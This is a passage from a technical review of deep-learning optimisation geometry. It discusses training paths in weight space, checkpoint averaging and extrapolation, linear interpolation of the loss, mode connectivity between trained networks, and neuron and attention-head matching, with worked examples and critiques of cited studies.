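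The valley also helps resolve a dispute about whether training takes place in only a few directions. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) studied the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the loss. It found that the gradient soon lies mostly within the few directions of highest curvature, roughly one per class, and that these directions then change slowly. If training took place only in these directions, one could follow a network with millions of weights by tracking perhaps ten numbers.

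In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) kept only the part of each update that lay in the steep directions, and the loss stopped falling. When they removed that part instead, training worked about as well as with the full updates.

In the valley at (1, 0), the gradient is (100, −1), so 99.99% of its squared length points across the valley. An optimiser that kept only this part would flip the sign of x₁ forever and leave the loss at 50, while discarding it would not slow movement along the valley. The gradient can therefore be concentrated in a few directions that contribute almost nothing to lasting progress, so forecasting a run requires the small part that remains.

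### What averaging checkpoints reveals

If much of the short-term movement cancels, averaging several checkpoints should reveal the slower movement. *Extra-Merge* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried this on the later part of language-model pretraining. They averaged eight checkpoints spaced 500 steps apart, moved the window forward by one checkpoint, and averaged again.

The loss on the straight line between two successive raw checkpoints was lower in the middle than at either end, as it would be if the checkpoints lay on opposite sides of a valley. Between successive averaged checkpoints, the loss fell steadily. Zhou and colleagues then applied PCA to five checkpoints at a time, in GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 124 million to 2 billion weights. The first component explained more than 94% of the variance for averaged checkpoints, while the variance for raw checkpoints was spread over several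 components. They conclude that averaging collapses the path onto a line.

They rejected the idea that averaging alone could produce this result, arguing that averaging a random walk would shrink its cloud of points but leave it spherical. They did not account for the overlap between the windows. The move from one average to the next is one eighth of the sum of eight successive updates, and the following move shares seven of those eight. Even in a driftless walk, successive moves therefore have a correlation of 7/8, and averaging raises the share of the first component from 65% to 96%.

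The table gives original calculations for four simple kinds of path in many dimensions. "Jitter" is noise added independently to the position at each checkpoint, so it does not accumulate. In the third row, the steps of the walk are 0.86 times the size of the jitter. In the last row, the drift per interval is a quarter the size of the jitter.

| Path | Sign agreement with next five intervals | First component, five raw checkpoints | First component, five averages | Pooled R², 121 raw checkpoints |
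|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jitter around a fixed point | 33% | 25% | 65% | 0.01 |
| Driftless walk | 50% | 65% | 96% | 0.60 |
| Driftless walk plus jitter | 42% | 42% | 92% | 0.56 |
| Steady drift plus jitter | 42% | 35% | 94% | 0.99 |

In the last row, the weights reverse direction about as often as they do in Pythia, and the raw checkpoints look scattered, but the averaged checkpoints lie almost on a line. Over 121 checkpoints the path is nearly straight, although the total distance travelled between checkpoints is almost six times the net displacement.

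But the row above it, which describes movement with no preferred direction, matches nearly as well. The 94% rules out pure jitter, so something in these runs moves slowly, but not necessarily in a fixed direction. The R² of individual weights over a long run would distinguish the two explanations, and neither Zhou and colleagues nor Wang, Tang and Qi report it.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the first principal component still explained more than 80% of the variance when they extended the analysis to 16 averaged checkpoints. A random walk without drift, averaged in the same way, would give about 84%, so this result doesn't settle the question. Their mathematical argument doesn't settle it either. It proves that averaging removes oscillations across a valley and that PCA can then recover the direction along it, but it assumes that the valley is straight and that the weights drift steadily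 along it.

### Extrapolating from the averages

Zhou and colleagues also use the averages to improve the model without further gradient steps. Their method, Extra-Merge, finds the main direction of the last four averages. It starts from the newest average and moves along this direction in small steps, checking the validation loss. It stops when the loss is no longer lower than at the starting point, and keeps the weights with the lowest validation loss.

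In GPT-2 models with up to 1.55 billion weights and LLaMA models with up to 2 billion, Extra-Merge gave a lower validation loss than either the raw checkpoint or the plain average. The advantage of plain averaging faded as the learning rate fell towards the end of training, but the advantage of Extra-Merge persisted. Extra-Merge also worked for a small GPT-2 trained with Muon.

Part of the gain may come from correcting the lag that averaging introduces. The average of eight checkpoints corresponds to a point 3.5 intervals before the newest one, or 1,750 steps at this spacing. If the weights are drifting, the first part of the extrapolation only moves the average up to the current state of training, without the noise. That is useful, but it doesn't predict where training will go next.

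The largest test used public checkpoints of the 12-billion-weight Pythia model, from steps 130,000 to 140,000. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 56.88% for the raw model, 57.07% for the plain average and 57.47% for Extra-Merge. These figures are weak evidence, because Zhou and colleagues chose how far to extrapolate using the same average score. On ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 science questions, the gain over plain averaging is about six questions. The method also requires four averages of ten checkpoints each, but the eleven checkpoints they list contain only two full windows of ten.

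### Branches from one checkpoint

Repeating training from the same starting point helps show how much of a path's direction is due to chance. Runs dominated by a strong drift towards better weights would move in nearly the same direction, while unrelated random walks in a space with this many dimensions would be almost perpendicular.

In *Trajectory Soup*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) started five training branches from a single checkpoint of a pretrained language model, which has 7.9 billion weights and uses 1.3 billion of them for any one token. The branches continued on the same data distribution but differed in data order, learning rate, batch size, learning-rate schedule or optimiser. Huang and colleagues averaged checkpoints within each branch, used PCA to find each branch's main direction, and compared the directions.

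The cosine between the main directions of any two branches was positive but small, so the branches share some drift, but most of each direction is specific to its branch. This would be expected if much of each direction came from accumulated noise, although the different recipes may also have made the branches diverge. Either way, a line fitted to one run poorly predicts where a slightly different run would go.

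The branches were still compatible, in that mixing the averaged weights of two branches gave a lower validation loss than either average alone. The gain in benchmark score was larger for pairs whose directions were less aligned, with a correlation of −0.80. There are only ten pairs and each branch appears in four of them, so the reported p-value of 0.005 overstates the certainty.

Trajectory Soup turns this into a training method. It selects the checkpoints with the lowest validation loss in each branch, averages them, and then averages the branches. With three fully trained branches, the mean benchmark score was 68.96, compared with 68.55 for the best average from a single run. The score was 68.72 when the branches shared the token budget of one run, and 69.08 with five full branches. The differences are small, but most of the advantage remained after Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the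 models in the same way.

### Similar paths in predictions

Networks can move in unrelated directions in weight space while learning to make similar predictions. Mao and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, representing each checkpoint by the class probabilities it assigns to every image in a dataset. Unlike weights, these probabilities can be compared across networks of different sizes and designs.

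The training paths of many image classifiers lay close to a single surface with few effective dimensions. Architecture affected the path much more than the optimiser, regularisation or starting weights did. Larger networks followed similar paths to smaller ones but moved along them faster. Even networks that started with very different predictions approached the solution along similar paths.

Some of this similarity is unsurprising, since most classifiers start with nearly uniform predictions and all successful ones end close to the correct labels. The paths between those endpoints could still differ.

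*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao et al., 2025) explains the path that linear models follow during training. The path's number of effective dimensions depends on how quickly the eigenvalues of the input correlation matrix fall off, how large the correct outputs are relative to the starting weights, and how long training lasts. The eigenvalues measure how strongly the inputs vary in different directions, and a linear model first learns the directions in which they vary most.

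For example, suppose the eigenvalues are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Under gradient flow on the squared error, the model has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the component with eigenvalue λ by time t. At t = 10, the four fractions are more than 99.9%, 63%, 10% and 1%. Even if there were thousands more components with ever smaller eigenvalues, the predictions would have moved appreciably in only two or three directions. The path is low-dimensional, but it bends each time the model finishes learning one component and starts learning mostly the next, so a straight line fitted to its beginning would miss most of what the model learns later.

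## Does the loss fall steadily along the straight line from start to finish?

The loss may fall smoothly along the straight line between the starting and final weights even if training follows a curved path. Researchers first tested this because they feared that training would get stuck in local minima, where every small change to the weights raises the loss even though better weights exist elsewhere.

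### The 2014 experiment

In *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) trained seven models and measured each one's loss at points along the straight line from its starting weights to its final weights. The models included classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, a CIFAR-10 classifier and a small language model.

In most cases the loss fell all the way along the line, and the curve was nearly convex apart from a flat stretch at the start. Measuring the loss of an MNIST network at 200 points along the line revealed no hidden bumps. The two exceptions were the CIFAR-10 network, which had a low, wide barrier near its starting point, and one generative model, whose line contained a second local minimum with a high loss. SGD had gone around that minimum.

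The loss curve has the same shape for the two-weight network from earlier, whose output is ab and whose target is 1. On the line from (0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1), the loss falls by only 5% over the first tenth of the distance. It falls faster and faster until just past halfway, then more and more slowly until the end.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that SGD succeeds because these tasks are relatively easy to optimise. They pointed out that a coarse search along a single line would be enough to train the network if one knew the right direction. They also acknowledged that they had studied only models already known to perform well.

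### How often the property holds

A trained network has the monotonic linear interpolation property if the training loss never rises along the straight line from its starting weights to its final ones. Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021) named the property in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*.

Researchers trained hundreds of networks with a deliberately wide range of settings, kept those that reached a low training loss, and checked the loss at 50 points on each line. When their results for each learning rate are added up, the loss fell steadily for 307 of 454 classifiers of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes). The table shows how many failed. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using their average and spread over the current batch of examples.

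| Optimiser | Failures without batch normalisation | Failures with batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 4 of 84 | 40 of 180 |
| Adam | 4 of 60 | 99 of 130 |

Most failures involved batch normalisation, and Adam made little difference without it. The gap is partly because networks without batch normalisation could not train with Adam at the highest learning rates. But even at rates of 0.03 or lower, the loss failed to fall steadily for 63 of 94 networks trained using Adam with batch normalisation, compared with 4 of 60 without it.

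Failures were also more common at higher learning rates. With SGD and batch normalisation, none of the 116 networks trained at rates up to 0.1 failed, compared with 36 of 40 at rates of 1 or 3. With Adam and batch normalisation, failures rose from 4 of 24 at a rate of 0.001 to 15 of 22 at 0.003.

On CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, the loss did not fall steadily along the straight line for 65 of 334 networks, and 52 of those 65 used batch normalisation. These proportions don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary training, because the experiments included many settings that practitioners would avoid.

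Lucas and colleagues also trained two small RoBERTa-type language models, which use the transformer design of today's large models. The loss fell steadily from both starting points to both solutions. But each model trained for only about two hours on a free GPU, so this is weak evidence about pretraining at scale. Most of the other evidence from this period comes from image classifiers that are tiny by current standards.

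### Does moving further cause the loss to rise?

Lucas and colleagues found that the loss more often failed to fall steadily along the line in networks whose weights had moved further from their starting values. In one experiment on MNIST, the weights moved a distance of 8 to 14 with SGD at learning rates up to 0.03, and about 350 with Adam. The loss fell steadily along the line in these SGD runs. When they started with SGD and switched to Adam, even after 50 of the 200 epochs, the loss did not fall steadily along the line in any run.

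One experiment combined the two optimisers to test whether the direction or the size of Adam's steps caused the failures. The loss fell steadily along the line in every run that used Adam's directions with SGD's step sizes, and in none that used SGD's directions with Adam's step sizes. In the latter runs, the weights moved a distance of about 382 on average. This is good evidence that the large steps caused the failures in this network.

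They also proved a theorem that helps explain why distance matters. As the weights move along the line, the network's outputs trace a curve. If this curve ends at the correct outputs and turns by less than 90 degrees in total, the squared error falls all the way. To move away from the correct outputs, the curve would have to head at least 90 degrees away from them, and then turn back by at least that much to reach them.

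If the weights barely move, the outputs are nearly linear in them, and the curve the outputs trace along the line is nearly straight. A nearly straight curve is enough to make the loss fall steadily, but it isn't necessary. In the MNIST experiment, the curves turned by an average of 31 to 65 degrees with SGD at the lower learning rates and about 409 degrees with Adam. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.1, they turned by an average of 167 degrees, and the loss still fell steadily.

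Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, found a counterexample to the rule about distance. They trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at three fixed learning rates, and the weights moved 0.22, 0.88 and 1.03 times the length of the starting weight vector. The loss on test images fell steadily for the shortest and longest distances but not for the middle one.

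Distance is therefore an unreliable guide when it differs only moderately between runs. But 1.03 is only 17% more than 0.88, whereas the distances in the MNIST experiment differed by a factor of more than 20. The counterexample therefore doesn't rule out that very large movements have a strong effect.

### Why the loss often stays high until the end

Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, found a different curve from the one Goodfellow and colleagues saw. In larger, more modern image classifiers, the loss stays high along most of the line and drops only near the end. A barrier appears if the line starts from a checkpoint early in training instead of from the initial weights.

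The starting loss may explain much of this difference. A classifier that guesses evenly among ten classes has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, and an untrained network is usually close to that. If the networks along the line are no better than guessing, the curve from the untrained network looks flat. The same networks would form a barrier on a line starting from a checkpoint with a loss of 1.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation*, explained why the networks along the line can perform so poorly. In a network with r layers, the input signal passes through r weight matrices. If the starting weights are small, each matrix at a fraction α of the way along the line is about α times its final value, so the signal is about α^r times its final strength. A bias in the last layer isn't multiplied by any weight matrix, so it grows in proportion to α.

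For example, suppose at the end of training the weights of a ten-layer network contribute 10 to the score of the correct class, while a rival class has a bias higher by 1. Halfway along the line, the weights contribute only 10/2¹⁰, or about 0.01, while the rival's advantage from its bias is 0.5, so the network picks the rival. The correct class overtakes it when 10α¹⁰ exceeds α, at α ≈ 0.77. In a network with four layers, this would happen at α ≈ 0.46. Until then, the network assigns every example to the class with the largest bias, and its accuracy is no better than chance.

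The biases differ even when all classes are equally common because the network learns some classes before others. Once it has learned a class, that class's own examples stop pushing its bias up, but examples of classes it hasn't learned yet still push that bias down. Wang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, the last class to be learned ends up with the largest bias. They saw the same order in networks that learned two or three MNIST digits, but not always in other experiments.

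Training networks without biases greatly shortened the plateau in the error rate but hardly changed the loss curve. Biases therefore explain much of the error plateau, while the loss stays high mainly because the signal from the weights is weak. Greater depth and smaller starting weights lengthened both plateaus, as the theory predicts.

### Does a smooth line mean that training was easy?

Goodfellow and colleagues' conclusion about the ease of optimisation has not held up well. Wang and colleagues constructed a function whose value falls along a convex curve from suitable starting points to the minimum, even though the function is NP-hard to minimise, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general.

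They also constructed a function that is easy to minimize but whose loss does not always fall steadily along the straight line. It has two weights and is shaped like a circular trough around a central hill, with the trough tilted towards its lowest point. Gradient flow from almost any starting point runs down into the trough and around it to the minimum. But the straight line to the minimum from the opposite side of the trough crosses the hill, so the loss rises along part of it.

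Real networks can also train well when the loss doesn't fall steadily along the line. In the experiments by Lucas and colleagues, MNIST networks without this property had an average test accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 97.1% for those with it. Conversely, the loss still fell steadily along the line when they replaced some or all of the training labels with random ones, and in some runs on small datasets where training was unstable.

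Vlaar and Frankle looked for a link between a steady fall in loss along the line and test accuracy by changing one part of ResNet-18's training at a time. Pretraining on ImageNet made the loss fall steadily and raised accuracy. Using less training data also made the loss fall steadily, but lowered accuracy. Without weight decay, some runs had barriers and others didn't. A moderate weight decay of 0.0001 gave a steady fall, but the most accurate networks used 0.0005, and their loss stayed near chance level until close to the end of the line.

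In a further test, training started from the weights at the top of a barrier. The loss there was higher than at the original random start, but training was faster and reached a test accuracy of 91.1% instead of 90.0%. Starting from points on either side of the peak worked about as well. A point on the line can therefore have a high loss and still be a good place to start training.

### What the line says about the path

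Whether the loss falls steadily along the straight line depends only on the two endpoints and the loss between them. In the earlier bowl example, it does fall steadily along the line, even though the training path turns by more than 80 degrees.

Lucas and colleagues showed this even more clearly in neural networks by drawing straight lines to a trained network from 15 random starting points not used in its training. When the loss fell steadily along the line from the real starting point, it also fell steadily along the lines from these. No training path connected these points to the trained network, so a steady fall in loss along the line cannot be evidence that the training path was straight.

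Goodfellow and colleagues stressed that SGD does not follow the line. In one MNIST network, the component of the weight vector along the line was at least two thirds of the vector's length throughout training, so the angle between the two could have been as large as 48 degrees. They also plotted the weights' distance from the line against their progress along it, and noticed that a random walk in many dimensions produces almost the same arc as SGD.

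This arc is a semicircle for a random walk without drift. If the walk's net displacement is L, then after a fraction u of the steps it has moved uL along the line and is L√(u(1 − u)) away from it. Halfway through, both distances are L/2. So a plot of this kind would look orderly even if training had no preferred direction.

Under gradient flow the loss never rises, so if the weights followed the straight line, the loss would have to fall along it. A rise on the line therefore means that the weights went around it, unless the optimiser took steps large enough to jump across. The rises that Lucas and colleagues found are evidence against straight paths, but a steady fall is compatible with either a straight or a curved path.

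In *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026) studied networks that learn to satisfy a differential equation instead of fitting labelled data. They trained small networks with Adam on a one-dimensional equation, using two forms of the loss and three scales of starting weights. The loss fell steadily along the line in all 60 runs. On a harder problem, the twisting of an elastic disc, it fell steadily in 18 of 20 runs.

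They also applied PCA to one training path for each problem and form of the loss. The first component explained 79% and 80% of the variance for the one-dimensional equation, and 90% and 92% for the disc. The paths thus lay closer to a single line for the disc, the problem in which the loss sometimes did not fall steadily along the straight line from start to finish.

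## When are two trained networks joined by a straight line of low loss?

The loss along the straight line between two trained networks shows whether their runs ended in the same low-loss region, which helps show how training depends on chance. If several runs start from the same checkpoint, use the data in different orders and still end in the same region, then the order of the data did not determine the region.

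### Measuring the barrier

The loss barrier between two networks θ_A and θ_B is

B = max over α of [L((1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B) − (1 − α)L(θ_A) − αL(θ_B)], with α between 0 and 1

The two subtracted terms give the loss one would expect if it changed evenly from one end to the other. Here is an example with five points:

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the line | 0.100 | 0.220 | 0.450 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
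| Expected from the ends | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.150 | 0.175 | 0.200 |
| Excess | 0 | 0.095 | 0.300 | 0.125 | 0 |

The barrier is 0.3, the largest excess. If it is close to zero, researchers call the two networks linearly mode connected.

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) defines the barrier slightly differently. It uses the share of wrong answers instead of the loss, and subtracts the average of the two ends. If the loss climbs evenly from 0.1 to 0.5, the formula above gives a barrier of zero, but subtracting the average gives 0.2. The two ways of subtracting agree when both networks are equally good, as they nearly are in most of the experiments below. The choice between loss and error can matter more, because a network's loss can rise when it becomes less confident, even if its answers stay the same.

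### When noise stops deciding the region

Frankle and colleagues developed a test called instability analysis:

1. Train a network from random weights to step k.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, giving each a different data order and different random alterations of the images.
4. Measure the error barrier between the two results.

They repeated this for many values of k, averaging over nine pairs of networks each time. They called a network stable from step k if the barrier was below 2 percentage points.

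When Frankle and colleagues copied each network before any training, only LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits, was stable. For the other networks, the error on the line between the two trained copies rose to the level of random guessing. But all of them became stable fairly early in training. The table also shows results for pruned networks, which had most of their weights removed.

| Network and data | Full network stable from | Pruned network stable from |
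|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | the start | the start |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 (3% of training) | step 500 (0.8%) |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 (1.6%) | step 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 (20%) | epoch 5 (5.5%) |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 (16%) | epoch 6 (3.5%) |

Frankle and colleagues found the same barriers when they restarted the learning-rate schedule after copying and trained ResNet-20 and VGG-16 copies for the full number of steps. So the trend does not arise because later copies have fewer steps left in which to diverge.

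The table uses errors on test images. On training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any of the steps tried. Whether a network counts as stable therefore also depends on the data and the threshold.

### Pruned networks

According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a randomly initialised network contains a much smaller network that could reach the same accuracy if trained alone. To look for one, researchers train the full network, delete the weights that end up smallest, reset the remaining weights to their starting values, and train again. This works for LeNet, but the pruned versions of ResNet-20, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 were 2.4 to 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full networks.

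Frankle and colleagues found that these failures coincided with instability. When they reset the remaining weights to their values from slightly later in training instead of from the start, the pruned networks became stable and, at about the same reset step, began to match the full network's accuracy. Pruned ResNet-20 and VGG-16 networks were also stable and matched the full network's accuracy when reset to the start, if the learning rate was lower or rose gradually.

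The link between stability and accuracy is specific to very sparse networks. The full ResNet-20 was unstable at the start of training but still reached 91.7% accuracy, so instability doesn't generally prevent good training. Stability doesn't guarantee full accuracy either, since randomly pruned LeNets had almost no barrier between them but were less accurate than the full network.

### What remains undecided

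After step 2,000, then, noise no longer determines which linearly connected region this ResNet-20 will end in. Instability analysis shows that all copies would end in the same region, but finding its location requires training at least one of them to the end.

The final weights also remain uncertain. Suppose the region is a round bowl in many dimensions with loss ½|θ|², and noise leaves each copy at distance r from the bottom, in unrelated directions. The copies are then √2·r apart, further from each other than from the bottom. The line between them has no barrier, and the loss at its midpoint is ¼r², half the ½r² at each end.

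The two networks can also behave differently. Two classifiers that each get 8% of images wrong could disagree on up to 16% of them, even if the error curve between them is flat. The path to the region may bend too, as in the earlier model with two weights.

### How small a change can redirect training

Frankle and colleagues gave their copies different noise at every step. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, isolated the effect of a single small change. They trained a network for some number of steps, copied it, and slightly changed the weights of one copy. They then trained both copies on the same data in the same order, so without the change the copies would have finished with identical weights.

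In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, changing the weights at the start of training by 0.01% of their size led to a large barrier between the trained networks. Changing a single weight was enough, even though this change was far smaller than the numerical noise from computer hardware.

Changes of the same size had much less effect after 0.5% of training (about 125 of the 25,000 steps), when the learning rate was still rising to its full value. Halfway through training, only a 10% change created a barrier.

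The effect of a change also depended on its direction. Most changes followed the gradient of an extra batch of examples, and others pointed in random directions. Both kinds led to high barriers at the very start of training, but later the random changes led to lower barriers than the gradient ones.

A longer learning-rate warm-up and a wider network with fewer layers each made training more stable. Combining the two helped further but did not eliminate the barriers caused by changes at the start of training. Training was less stable with Adam than with SGD. The evidence on batch size and weight decay is unclear because the main text and appendix of *The Butterfly Effect* give opposite directions for both effects.

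The butterfly comparison fits the sensitivity to tiny changes, but the exponential divergence typical of chaotic systems does not describe how the copies separate. Kwok and colleagues did not find exponential growth in either the distance between the copies or the barrier.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, ran a similar experiment with a change of size 10⁻⁷ and compared the copies at many later steps, not only at the end. In VGG-16, a large barrier appeared only if they made the change before about step 2,500 and compared the copies after that step. The weights also changed direction around this step, so a line fitted to earlier checkpoints would probably fail to predict the later weights. In ResNet-20, the sensitive period ended between steps 100 and 500.

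These figures differ from those of Frankle and colleagues, who found VGG-16 stable from step 1,000 and ResNet-20 from step 2,000. The difference for ResNet-20 makes sense because fresh noise at every step disturbs training more than one tiny change. The difference for VGG-16 is in the opposite direction, possibly because Zhou, Yang and colleagues measured the barrier in loss, which can rise while the error stays below the 2-point threshold. Both studies support an early sensitive period, but neither gives a step number that applies to other training recipes.

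The end of this period is not the start of lazy training, because the neural tangent kernel keeps changing afterwards.

### Networks that start from pretrained weights

Pretraining usually takes a network past its most sensitive period. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from late pretraining checkpoints, changes of up to 1% produced barriers that rounded to zero. When they pretrained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 instead, the barriers were at most 0.01. A network that had completed only 0.24% of pretraining was much more sensitive.

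These runs also show that one can infer little about the final weights from the absence of a barrier. Starting from the last CIFAR-100 checkpoint, a change of 0.001% at the first step left the two fine-tuned networks 39.4 apart, and a change a thousand times larger left them 40.4 apart. The barrier was zero in both cases, so even a tiny change altered the final weights considerably without moving them to another region.

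More pretraining did not always make language models more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model often used to classify text, from checkpoints taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint led to the largest barriers. They saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned OLMo, an open model with a billion weights, on school mathematics problems. They suggest that long pretraining may make a model brittle, but they did not test this explanation and averaged only two runs per setting.

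### Fine-tuned models in one region

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, compared pairs of image classifiers. The two classifiers in each pair started from the same weights, which were either pretrained on ImageNet or random, and were trained on chest X-rays, real photos, clip art or quick sketches. The paper found no barrier between networks fine-tuned from the pretrained weights, but clear barriers between networks trained from the random weights.

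They also measured distances between the weights. If two fine-tuned networks have each moved a distance d from the same starting weights and are s apart, the cosine between their displacements is 1 − s²/(2d²). The cosines in the table were calculated for this report, assuming both networks moved equally far.

| Data | Distance from pretrained start | Distance between fine-tuned networks | Cosine between displacements | Distance between networks trained from random weights |
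|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 237 | 200 | 0.64 | 255 |
| Clip art | 157 | 178 | 0.36 | 822 |
| Sketches | 195 | 219 | 0.37 | 777 |
| Real photos | 165 | 193 | 0.31 | 815 |

The two fine-tuned networks moved partly in the same direction, but on three of the four datasets most of each network's displacement was specific to its run. The same was true of the pretraining branches that Huang and colleagues compared, which could also be averaged. The X-ray row also shows that distance alone does not create barriers, since the networks trained from random weights were only slightly further apart there than the fine-tuned ones.

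*Model soups* (2022) turned this into a practical method. People usually fine-tune a model several times with different settings and keep the version that does best on validation data. Averaging the weights of several versions often gives a better model. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single model, while an ensemble requires running every model and combining their outputs.

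The bowl example suggests why averaging can help. If n models lie at a distance r from the bottom in unrelated directions, each has an excess loss of ½r², but their average has only ½r²/n. This works only if the models lie in the same region and their errors are largely independent. Averaging does not remove any displacement that all the models share.

### Groups that generalise differently

Two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights are not always joined by a straight line of low loss. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared BERT models that were fine-tuned on the same data and differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the new output layer. Some pairs had large loss barriers between them.

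One of the tasks was to judge whether one sentence implies another. "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat". A model that only checks whether the same words appear would accept both. Such a model can still do well on ordinary test data, where sentences with the same words often imply each other. Juneja and colleagues therefore also used a diagnostic dataset called HANS, which contains examples where this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

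The five models that did best on HANS were well connected to one another, and so were the five that did worst, but there were barriers between the two groups. These barriers appeared in the loss on ordinary validation data, although the groups differed mainly in their performance on unusual examples.

To sort all the models into groups, they used the convexity gap, a stricter measure than the barrier. It is the largest barrier on any part of the line. For example, if the loss at five points along the line is 0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5, the barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds its level at the ends. But the convexity gap is 0.2, because the loss rises by 0.2 between the two low points.

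The convexity gap divided the models into two clusters. Models in one cluster mostly ignored word order, while those in the other relied on grammatical structure, which led them to use other shortcuts. Cluster membership predicted performance on HANS much better than the sharpness of the loss around each model did. Juneja and colleagues also found clusters with different behaviour in models trained to recognise duplicate questions and in models trained to judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

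The clusters partly trapped the models during fine-tuning. On the duplicate-question task, some models near the boundary of the poorly generalising cluster moved towards the other one, while models near the centre of either cluster moved further into it. Juneja and colleagues conclude that a model's final strategy may be predictable early in training.

This prediction would be more useful than knowing that a run has become stable, because it concerns how the model will behave on unfamiliar data. But it requires a collection of other fine-tuned models whose behaviour is already known. The clusters also differed somewhat in their performance on ordinary data, so the geometry may reflect more than the generalisation strategy.

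### Matching the neurons

The experiments so far mostly concern networks that start from the same weights. When networks start from different random weights, there may be a barrier between them simply because the same neurons appear in a different order. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) obtains connected networks in two ways, by training copies of a partly trained network and by reordering the neurons of independently trained ones.

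Consider a network with two hidden neurons and the output

f(x) = ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With weights (1, −1), the output is the absolute value of x. Weights of (−1, 1) give exactly the same function, with the neurons swapped. But halfway between them, both weights are zero and so is the output. If the target is |x| and the inputs are 1 and −1, half the squared error is 0 at both ends and ½ in the middle. Swapping the neurons of one network makes the two identical and removes the barrier.

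The n neurons in a layer can be ordered in n! ways. For 512 neurons, that is more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ orders, too many to try. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) presents three faster algorithms. One looks for the order that brings the two networks' weights closest together, and another does the same for the neurons' activations. After such matching, independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 had no loss barrier between them. The algorithms took seconds to minutes, but failed on networks with narrow layers.

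Flipping signs, like reordering neurons, can leave a network's function intact. In the earlier network with output ab, the solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) differ only in sign, and reordering cannot align them because there is only one hidden neuron. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that in a family of linear networks with at least two neurons per hidden layer, reordering can always bring two perfect solutions into the same connected set, though the path between them may still be curved.

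Matching many networks is also harder than matching two. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that most evidence concerns pairs. If one reordering matches network A to B and another matches A to C, there may be no single reordering of A that does both. The same study found that one reordering could match two training runs at every step, with a low barrier between corresponding checkpoints. Two independent runs may thus pass through corresponding regions in the same order, although this does not show that either path is straight.

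*Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (2023) used matching to transfer a fine-tuning path from one pretrained network to another. After further fine-tuning, the resulting network was in nearly the same region as one fine-tuned from the second pretrained network in the usual way.

When Kwok and colleagues matched the neurons of their diverged ResNet-20 copies, the barriers remained, so different neuron orders do not explain the butterfly effect. The copies also started with their neurons in the same order. They probably learned different functions, although a better matching algorithm might still remove the barriers.

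### Matching transformers

Transformers have more symmetries than simple networks, which makes matching harder. An attention layer consists of several heads, and one can reorder these like neurons. Each head also has a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, and it uses only their product W_Q W_Kᵀ to decide how strongly one token attends to another. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves this product unchanged:

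W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

Many recent language models use rotary position encoding, which inserts a rotation between the two matrices. The rotation depends on the distance between the tokens, and M cancels only if it commutes with all of these rotations. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, worked out exactly which symmetries remain. For a head 128 numbers wide, rotary encoding reduces the free numbers in M from 16,384 to 128.

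They used this result to match attention layers in two stages. They first paired up the heads, then found the best M for each pair, along with a similar matrix for the rest of the head. In tests on small transformers, they gave the first attention layer new random weights and trained only that layer. Matching the heads alone left 62% to 91% of the original loss barrier, while the full method left about 7% to 12%.

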